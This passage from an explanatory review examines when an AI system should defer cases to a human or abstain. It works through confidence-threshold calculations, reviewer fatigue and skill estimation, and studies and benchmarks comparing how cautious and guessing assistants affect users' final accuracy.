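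On the deferred cases, the person is right 63.3% of the time and the AI would be right 58.3% of the time. This five-point advantage on a third of the cases raises team accuracy from 75% to about 76.7%, less than half the gain from deferring to the steadier person.

A manager who tested this person on a random sample would measure 70% accuracy, set the threshold at 70% and expect the team to be right 79% of the time. The team would actually be right 76.6% of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from overestimating the person's accuracy on hard cases, since the wrong threshold lowers team accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Testing on a random sample can therefore lead to a reasonable threshold but still greatly exaggerate the benefit of deferral.

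### Adding the cost of a person's time

The best threshold is lower when the person's time costs money. Suppose a wrong decision costs £10 and a review costs 50p. A review is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right decision by at least 5 percentage points. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the best threshold falls from 70% to 65%, and the deferral rate falls from 40% to 30%. The person reviews a quarter fewer cases, but team accuracy drops by only 0.25 points, from 79% to 78.75%. If a review costs £1, the deferral rate falls to 20% and team accuracy is 78%. At £2 or more, the AI should never defer to this person.

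Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the same rule for a form of the advice setting, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving a case takes effort worth λ. If the person's accuracy is a, they should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least:

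**a − λ / (1 + β)**

When λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the threshold is 55% for a person who is right 80% of the time, 65% for one who is right 90% of the time, and 75% for one who is never wrong. Even someone who is never wrong should accept many uncertain answers if checking takes that much effort. Raising β from 1 to 5, which makes mistakes more serious, raises that person's threshold from 75% to about 92%.

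### Training an AI for its teammate

Bansal and colleagues also trained models to do well on the cases where a person would accept the model's answer, even if the models made more mistakes on the cases the person would solve alone. They simulated a person who had the same accuracy on every case and always followed the rule above.

In one test, the models predicted which hospital patients would die. When the person was never wrong, retraining a simple model in this way lowered its own accuracy by 0.4 points but raised the team's expected score from 0.694 to 0.760. The increase was about twice as large when the person was right 80% of the time. A less accurate person should accept more of the AI's answers, so a better AI can help on more cases.

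However, the expected score also rises when the AI becomes more confident in its right answers. When the researchers scored only the final decisions, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765 after retraining. This score also fell on the other three real data sets. On one of them, which concerned credit risk, the retrained model was always uncertain, so the simulated person decided every case, and the team's score fell from 0.575 to 0.500. These results don't show that this training method improves real decisions.

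People may also use the AI differently than the rule assumes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes a model in which people always keep their own answer when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI more often if it usually agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. An AI that specializes in a person's weak areas could then lose their trust by contradicting them in their strong areas, and they might ignore its advice where they need it most.

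Amin, Yin and Khanna suggest switching between two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they feel sure and another trained to be accurate where they feel unsure. In a test based on real people's accuracy and confidence, this improved team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. But the researchers simulated how people would respond to the advice, using the same assumptions they had based the design on. An AI that agrees with people's confident mistakes can't correct them, and people might trust it less if they noticed.

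People can sometimes adjust well to an AI that is better or worse than they are. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) gave each of 132 people an AI assistant that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. People labelled noisy pictures of everyday things, such as cars and dogs, more accurately with any of the three assistants than without one. Their accuracy was close to the ceiling, which is the share of pictures that either they or the AI got right.

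The researchers suggest that participants did well because they knew how good they were at recognizing everyday objects and saw the correct answer after every picture. These conditions were unusually favourable, since people who review loan applications or medical scans may wait months to learn whether they were right, or never find out.

### Tiredness during a working day

A person's skill can change within a few hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. In a set of picture labels collected online, Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session.

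In the simple model, the best deferral rate falls from 80% of cases to 40% when the person's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If the AI still defers 80%, the team is right 75% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

Lowering the threshold when the person gets tired helps, but planning ahead can help more. Suppose 100 cases arrive in a day. The person is right on 90% of the first 50 they review and on 70% of any after that.

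| Deferral rule | Cases the person reviews | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 90% all day | 80 | 85.0% |
| Threshold of 90%, then 70% once the person is tired | 65 | 86.5% |
| Threshold of 75% all day | 50 | 88.8% |

The last rule gives the best result with the least human work. It sends the person only the 50 cases the AI is least confident about, so they never review a case while tired.

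*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to plan in this way. The system counts the cases the person has already handled and learns how each new deferral will affect later ones. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than existing methods at every deferral rate.

All the people in these tests were simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then fell as they handled more cases, and never recovered within a session. The difficulty of an image did not affect their chance of error. On one set of images, their accuracy peaked at 80–100% then fell towards 40–50%, a far steeper decline than the 11 points among the radiologists. The benefit of planning ahead would probably be smaller for people who tire more slowly.

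Mou and colleagues built a system that also learns from whether the person's recent decisions were right. They trained it on simulated people whose accuracy changed over time in one of three patterns, each taken from a real picture labeller. It raised team accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points for the three patterns, compared with a system that ignored time.

The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with the labellers' real ones, in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but each labeller had given only 200 answers, and the researchers had already used those answers to estimate how that person's accuracy changed. The system had in effect already learned when each labeller would do badly, so the gains may be smaller in a new session. The labellers also worked without an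 AI, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to deferrals.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern over time. When the system wasn't told whether recent decisions were right, team accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. If people tire predictably, a fixed schedule of thresholds might therefore work almost as well as tracking each decision. Recent results mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

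### Learning the best number from people's results

A system can also find a good deferral rate by trying several and comparing the results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from 800 participants. In each task, 20 patients needed appointments at a fictional hospital, and the goal was to give them times they were likely to attend. An algorithm assigned the patients it was most confident about and left the rest, between 5 and 20 patients, to a participant, who had two minutes to finish.

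The researchers then ran a second algorithm on the recorded results to find the best number of patients to defer. It increasingly chose numbers that had worked well, while still testing those it had tried less often. The best number was 18 of the 20. Results were worse when participants had to place all 20, perhaps because that was too many to place well in two minutes. The person's skill and the deferral rate therefore affected each other, whereas the simple model treats skill as fixed.

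The best number also varied with skill, but not in the order the simple model predicts. It was 20 for the top 40% of participants, 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%. The top group did best when the algorithm assigned nobody, so working with it brought them no benefit.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the bottom group did poorly whenever they had more than 10 patients to place, so the exact number above 10 made little difference. The bottom group's figure of 18 therefore doesn't mean that weaker participants should receive more cases than average ones. The experiment also favoured deferral, because participants saw accurate estimates of whether each patient would attend and the algorithm had inaccurate ones. The high numbers may not apply to jobs where the AI has information as good as the person's.

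### Estimating skill from a few decisions

A system needs to know how often a person is right to set a threshold for them, but it may have only a few checked decisions to go on. Suppose the person's true accuracy, h, is 70%, and the system sets the threshold, t, to the share of n checked decisions that the person got right. Because the loss is (t − h)², chance errors in the estimate reduce team accuracy by about 0.7 × 0.3 / n on average. That is about one percentage point with 20 checked decisions and about 0.2 points with 100.

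A system with little data on each person may do better using the group's average accuracy. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, using the average for everyone lowers accuracy by 0.25 points. A person's own record becomes the better guide only after about 84 checked decisions. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 21 are enough.

Combining the group's average with the person's own record gives a better estimate than either alone. Suppose reviewers average 70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a new reviewer gets 18 of their first 20 decisions right. The system should estimate this reviewer's accuracy at about 74%, not 90%, because much of such a good start is probably luck.

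One number may not be enough to describe a person's skill if they are good at some kinds of case and bad at others. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) describes a system that adapts to someone it has never worked with by using a small set of their past decisions. When it receives a picture of a car, for example, it gives more weight to how the person judged earlier pictures of cars. It can then defer pictures of cars to someone who recognizes cars well but makes many mistakes on other pictures.

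One version of the system answered nearly 99% of cases itself when it had no past decisions for a person. A new reviewer would receive almost no work and have little chance to build up a record. *Learning to Defer to a Population* suggests treating a new reviewer as an average expert until their decisions are available. Zhang and colleagues also tested this system with their simulated people and found only small improvements over simpler methods on image sets with few categories.

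A similar problem can arise later, because a system gets data about a person only from the cases it defers to them. If it has stopped deferring to someone who was tired, it gets no data showing when that person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check. They also warn that employers could use records of each person's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using the records only for deferral.

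### Practice and loss of skill

Practice can raise the best deferral rate by making the person more accurate. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters improved by 7.6 points. In the simple model, the same gain for a person who starts at 70% accuracy would move the best rate from 40% to about 55%. The best form of help can also change with practice, as it did in that experiment.

Relying heavily on an AI might instead make people worse at a task, because they would rarely do it themselves. The fact-checking experiment can't show whether this happens, since its raters practiced regularly. Under delegation, people would also see mostly unusual or difficult cases and could become less familiar with ordinary ones.

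If skill fades without practice, lowering the deferral rate as a person's accuracy falls could speed up the decline. When accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the best rate halves, and so does the person's practice. A better AI could start the same process by deferring fewer cases.

Deferring some extra cases for practice would lower team accuracy only slightly at first. If a person's accuracy has slipped from 70% to 65%, leaving the threshold at 70% lowers team accuracy by 0.25 percentage points and gives them a third more cases than the best rate would. To test whether that is enough practice to maintain their skill, researchers could randomly assign people to different deferral rates for several months, then test everyone on the same cases without the AI.

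## What carries over to an assistant that says it does not know?

The rule for when to defer carries over to a general assistant, but most of the evidence about how well people do on deferred cases does not. When a chatbot says it doesn't know, its users get more answers right only if they do better on those questions on their own than they would with the chatbot's guess. Researchers have measured how often language models abstain and what people think of it, but nobody seems to have measured how often users end up with the right answer.

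### What changes when nobody takes over the case

A deferral system hands each case to someone whose job is to decide it. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude abstains under different conditions:

- No expert is waiting for the question. It goes back to the person who asked, usually because they didn't know the answer.
- The assistant doesn't know how skilled the user is, and the same user may know a lot about tax and nothing about medicine. It therefore can't easily fit its confidence threshold to the user's accuracy.
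- Answers are open-ended. Someone who guesses whether a sentence is accurate will be right about half the time, but someone who guesses the year of a treaty will almost always be wrong.
- The user may search the web, ask another model or give up, so accuracy on withheld questions depends on what the user does next.
- The user can overrule every answer, so an assistant always works in the advice setting.

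Most experiments on deferral used tasks with a short list of possible answers and paid people to answer every question. Any conclusion about assistants is therefore an inference from these experiments, and it is weakest for open-ended questions that the user can leave unanswered.

### A cautious assistant against a frequent guesser

Suppose users have 100 questions. A cautious assistant answers 60 of them and gets 57 right (95%). A frequent guesser answers all 100 and gets 80 right. Users accept every answer they get, and they find the right answer to a share u of the withheld questions by themselves. The final number of right answers is:

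**cautious assistant: 57 + 40u**

**frequent guesser: 80**

The cautious assistant does better only if u is above 23/40, or 57.5%.

If the two assistants use the same model and differ only in their confidence thresholds, they give the same answers to the first 60 questions. The guesser must then get 23 of the other 40 right, which is also 57.5%. The break-even point therefore matches the ordinary deferral rule. A user who takes all 40 withheld questions to the guesser gets 80 right answers, the same as someone who asked the guesser first.

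A user with a search engine might easily score above 57.5% on yes-or-no questions, but not on harder ones. Unaided participants in Xu and colleagues' study scored only 28.4% on the questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about.

### When users catch some of the errors

Users don't accept every answer, so suppose they correct a share k of the wrong answers they see and leave the right ones alone. The guesser gives them 20 wrong answers and the cautious assistant gives them three, so their checking raises the guesser's accuracy more. The break-even point rises to 57.5% plus 42.5 percentage points times k.

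| Share of wrong answers that users correct | Final accuracy with the guesser | Accuracy users need on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 61.8% |
| 25% | 85% | 68.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 78.8% |

Real users also overrule right answers. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, users overruled about 48% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones. At those rates, final accuracy with the guesser would fall to 76%. The break-even point would still be about 68%, because the same users would also overrule many of the cautious assistant's right answers. These rates come from yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. On an open-ended question, a user who spots an error still has to find the right answer.

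A user who could answer 80% of the questions that one assistant declines to answer could do as well on them with an assistant that guesses, by ignoring the guesses. A guess therefore does harm only if it changes what the user does, for example because they accept it instead of looking for the answer themselves, or can't tell which answers need checking.

The second problem can be large. Suppose a user has time to research 40 of the 100 questions and gets 80% of those right. With the cautious assistant, the user researches the 40 withheld questions and finishes with 57 + 32 = 89 right. If the guesser doesn't mark its doubtful answers, the user has to pick 40 questions at random and finishes with 48 + 32 = 80. If it does mark them, the user can research those 40 and also reach 89. The whole benefit in this example comes from knowing which answers are doubtful. Withholding them helps only if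 users would otherwise accept them without researching them.

### Two leading models on one knowledge test

Final accuracy counts an unanswered question the same as a wrong answer, which is often too harsh. If users look nothing up, the cautious assistant leaves them with 57 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 40 blanks, while the guesser leaves them with 80 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer scores 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −p, the cautious assistant scores higher when p is above 23/17, or about 1.35. Someone checking the dose of a drug would probably set p far higher.

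*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses, because a test that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to abstain. The questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, with no penalty for declining to answer. This sets p at 1, so a model gains on average from guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The cautious assistant in the example would score 54 and the guesser 60.

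Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could answer, also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The table compares the model with the highest accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the model with the highest net score, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' summary gives Fable's accuracy, Carbon's hallucination rate and the net scores of both models. The other figures follow from the definitions.

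| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Withheld or only partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Right when it gave a full answer | about 76% | about 93% |

When Fable didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 69% of the time. This hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of its full answers that were wrong, which was about 24%.

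Carbon resembles the cautious assistant in the example and Fable resembles the guesser, though Fable did decline some questions. If users accepted every full answer and got the same share of the remaining questions right with either model, Carbon would lead to higher final accuracy once that share passed about 35%. This calculation treats partial answers as refusals. The models also differ in what they know, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

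### Do language models abstain on the right questions?

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model withholds only wrong answers. Some of Carbon's withheld answers may have been correct. In an earlier test that Nahar and colleagues describe, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but it refused to answer 57% of the questions that had an answer. A good abstention policy has to avoid both hallucinations and unnecessary refusals.

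In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when they should. They added an abstain option to multiple-choice medical exam questions and used a language model to remove a key detail from some of them, to make them unanswerable. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right on 77.6% of the altered questions they labelled. The model under review abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where it should have. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time.

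Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random on these questions would have been right about 77.6% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the model chose well or badly. The percentages would fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them justified, and chance alone would produce about the same number of justified abstentions.

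Larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference in this study. Asking models to reason step by step barely changed how often they abstained, and Alibaba's Qwen models were slightly more accurate but slightly less likely to abstain with their "thinking" mode on. Offering the option to abstain increased the models' measured uncertainty more than removing a key detail did.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing the correct answer from the list and adding the option "I abstain", with a warning about clinical consequences. Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. This is strong evidence that models tend to pick an answer from a list, but weaker evidence about chat, where the model has no list and can express uncertainty in its own words.

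*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites both studies for the claim that abstention is "close to orthogonal to accuracy", or nearly unrelated to it. The studies support the narrower claim that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at abstaining. But Machcha and colleagues also found that models were generally less accurate, and abstained more often, in settings where they were more uncertain. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that their abstentions mostly didn't reflect.

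Training can bring out more of this information. Tang and Chen trained the same medical model in two ways, once to write its answer as text and once to give a probability for every possible answer. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, but with probabilities the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 26 percentage points to 8 on image classification and from 30 to 1 on chest X-ray findings. The probability version also had an extra component and more training signals per image, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which an open-ended question doesn't have.

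A general assistant's confidence threshold has a further problem, which is that the same confidence can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different subjects. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of language models' uncertainty varied with medical specialty and question type. It probably varies at least as much between medicine, law and cookery, though that is an inference.

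Abstaining more can also lower accuracy on the cases the assistant still answers. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the confidence threshold for answering never lowers this accuracy if and only if the answers removed are never more accurate, on average, than those that remain. For example, if answers with 70–80% confidence are right 85% of the time and more confident ones 82%, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowers this accuracy.

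Doku found that abstaining worked well when a system was uncertain because it had little data, but less well when the world had changed since training. In a test on film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past observations broke the condition as often as random abstention did. This suggests that an assistant could be most confident about outdated facts it has seen thousands of times, such as the name of a prime minister who has since left office.

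### Language models that hand cases to people

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a language model that defers with an explanation, using human participants. The model read written reports of spinal scans and judged whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the spine. It deferred the judgments whose probability was closest to 50%. For each of these, it gave the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

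Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 cases. They first answered each case alone, and only if they disagreed with the model did they see its guidance and have the chance to change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. The guidance helped them reach the right decision both when they had been wrong and when the model was wrong.

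This result is promising for systems that give their reasons when they defer, but the study had no group that learned only that the model disagreed. Some participants may have corrected themselves because the disagreement made them reread the report. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which may have kept them from simply adopting it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no answer yet and may not have the relevant document to check.

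Strong and colleagues also compared two ways to measure the model's confidence. The probability the model wrote in its reply was off by 27 percentage points on average, while an estimate from its internal activity was off by only 1 point. About 95% of the correct answers were "no", which makes the second figure look better than it should. With more weight on the less common probabilities, the errors were 23 and 8 points. The internal estimate was also better for choosing which cases to defer. A chatbot's statement that it is "60% sure" can probably also be a worse guide than information inside the model, but the researchers had to train their internal estimate on labelled examples of one narrow task.

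In a later study from the same group, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), an AI for chest X-rays could decide alone, defer to radiologists, or defer and show them its prediction. The results come from existing readings of 324 X-rays, with no new participants. Radiologists had made the readings with and without AI help, and the researchers pooled several radiologists' opinions into one. The team was right on 97.5% of judgments when the AI could choose whether to show its prediction, compared with 92.0% when it deferred without ever showing it and 92.3% for radiologists who always saw it.

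The difference probably overstates the value of optional guidance. The system reached 97.5% even when it was given only the disease in question and no information about the individual X-ray. Plain deferral did no better than the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it learned accidental patterns from a small data set. On two larger data sets, where they simulated the AI and the guided readings, optional guidance beat plain deferral by 3.8 and 1.6 points.

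### A refusal, a hedged guess or the evidence

An assistant that isn't sure can decline outright, give its best guess with a warning, or pass on what it found without giving an answer. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, argue for something like the third option. They point out that ordinary deferral leaves the expert with no help on exactly the risky cases, and propose that the machine offer guidance and leave the decision to the person. Their results on a medical task were preliminary.

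The best reply depends on the user. The table compares two users on the 40 doubtful questions, where the assistant's guess is right 57.5% of the time. It is based on two assumptions. The first is that a warning makes users follow half of the guesses, without being able to tell good ones from bad. The second is that evidence adds six points, as quoted evidence did for the new raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

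| Reply to the doubtful questions | User who is right on 40% alone | User who is right on 70% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 40% | 70% |
| Hedged guess | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Evidence without an answer | 46% | 76% |
| Guess without a warning, always accepted | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The weaker user does best by accepting the guess, and the stronger one does best with the evidence. A bare refusal is never the best reply in this table, though it would compare better if the evidence were misleading or the guess were right less often.

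These figures are illustrative. The six points are inferred from a classification task in which raters with more practice gained nothing from the evidence. An assistant with no sources to quote might also give reasons from memory instead, as the assistant that misled people in Shi and colleagues' study did.

There is some direct evidence that a guess can be worse than no answer. Nahar and colleagues describe an experiment with an AI-generated persona that made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information about. When it did, users were more likely to get the question wrong, and they accepted the invented answer more than half the time. Because the AI had nothing to base these answers on, its guesses were probably much worse than the 57.5% in the example.

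Nahar and colleagues collected only ratings in their own experiment, so it can't show whether refusals lead to right answers. But participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. If people act on that preference, some will ask a less cautious assistant instead and end up with its guess.

### The missing experiment

No experiment described here measured final user accuracy with assistants that differ only in how often they abstain. To run one, researchers could record one model's answer and confidence for each of several hundred questions. They would then randomly assign people to assistants that use these same answers but withhold those below different confidence thresholds. One group would get every answer. Participants could search the web, ask another model or leave a question blank, as in ordinary life.

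The researchers would count right, wrong and blank final answers separately, and record how long people took. They would also need to measure how well people do without an assistant, since the break-even point depends on it. Other groups could get a hedged guess or the evidence instead of each refusal, with the threshold held constant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference when accuracy is around 80%, such an experiment would need about 6,300 answers in each group, or roughly 315 people answering 20 questions each. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.
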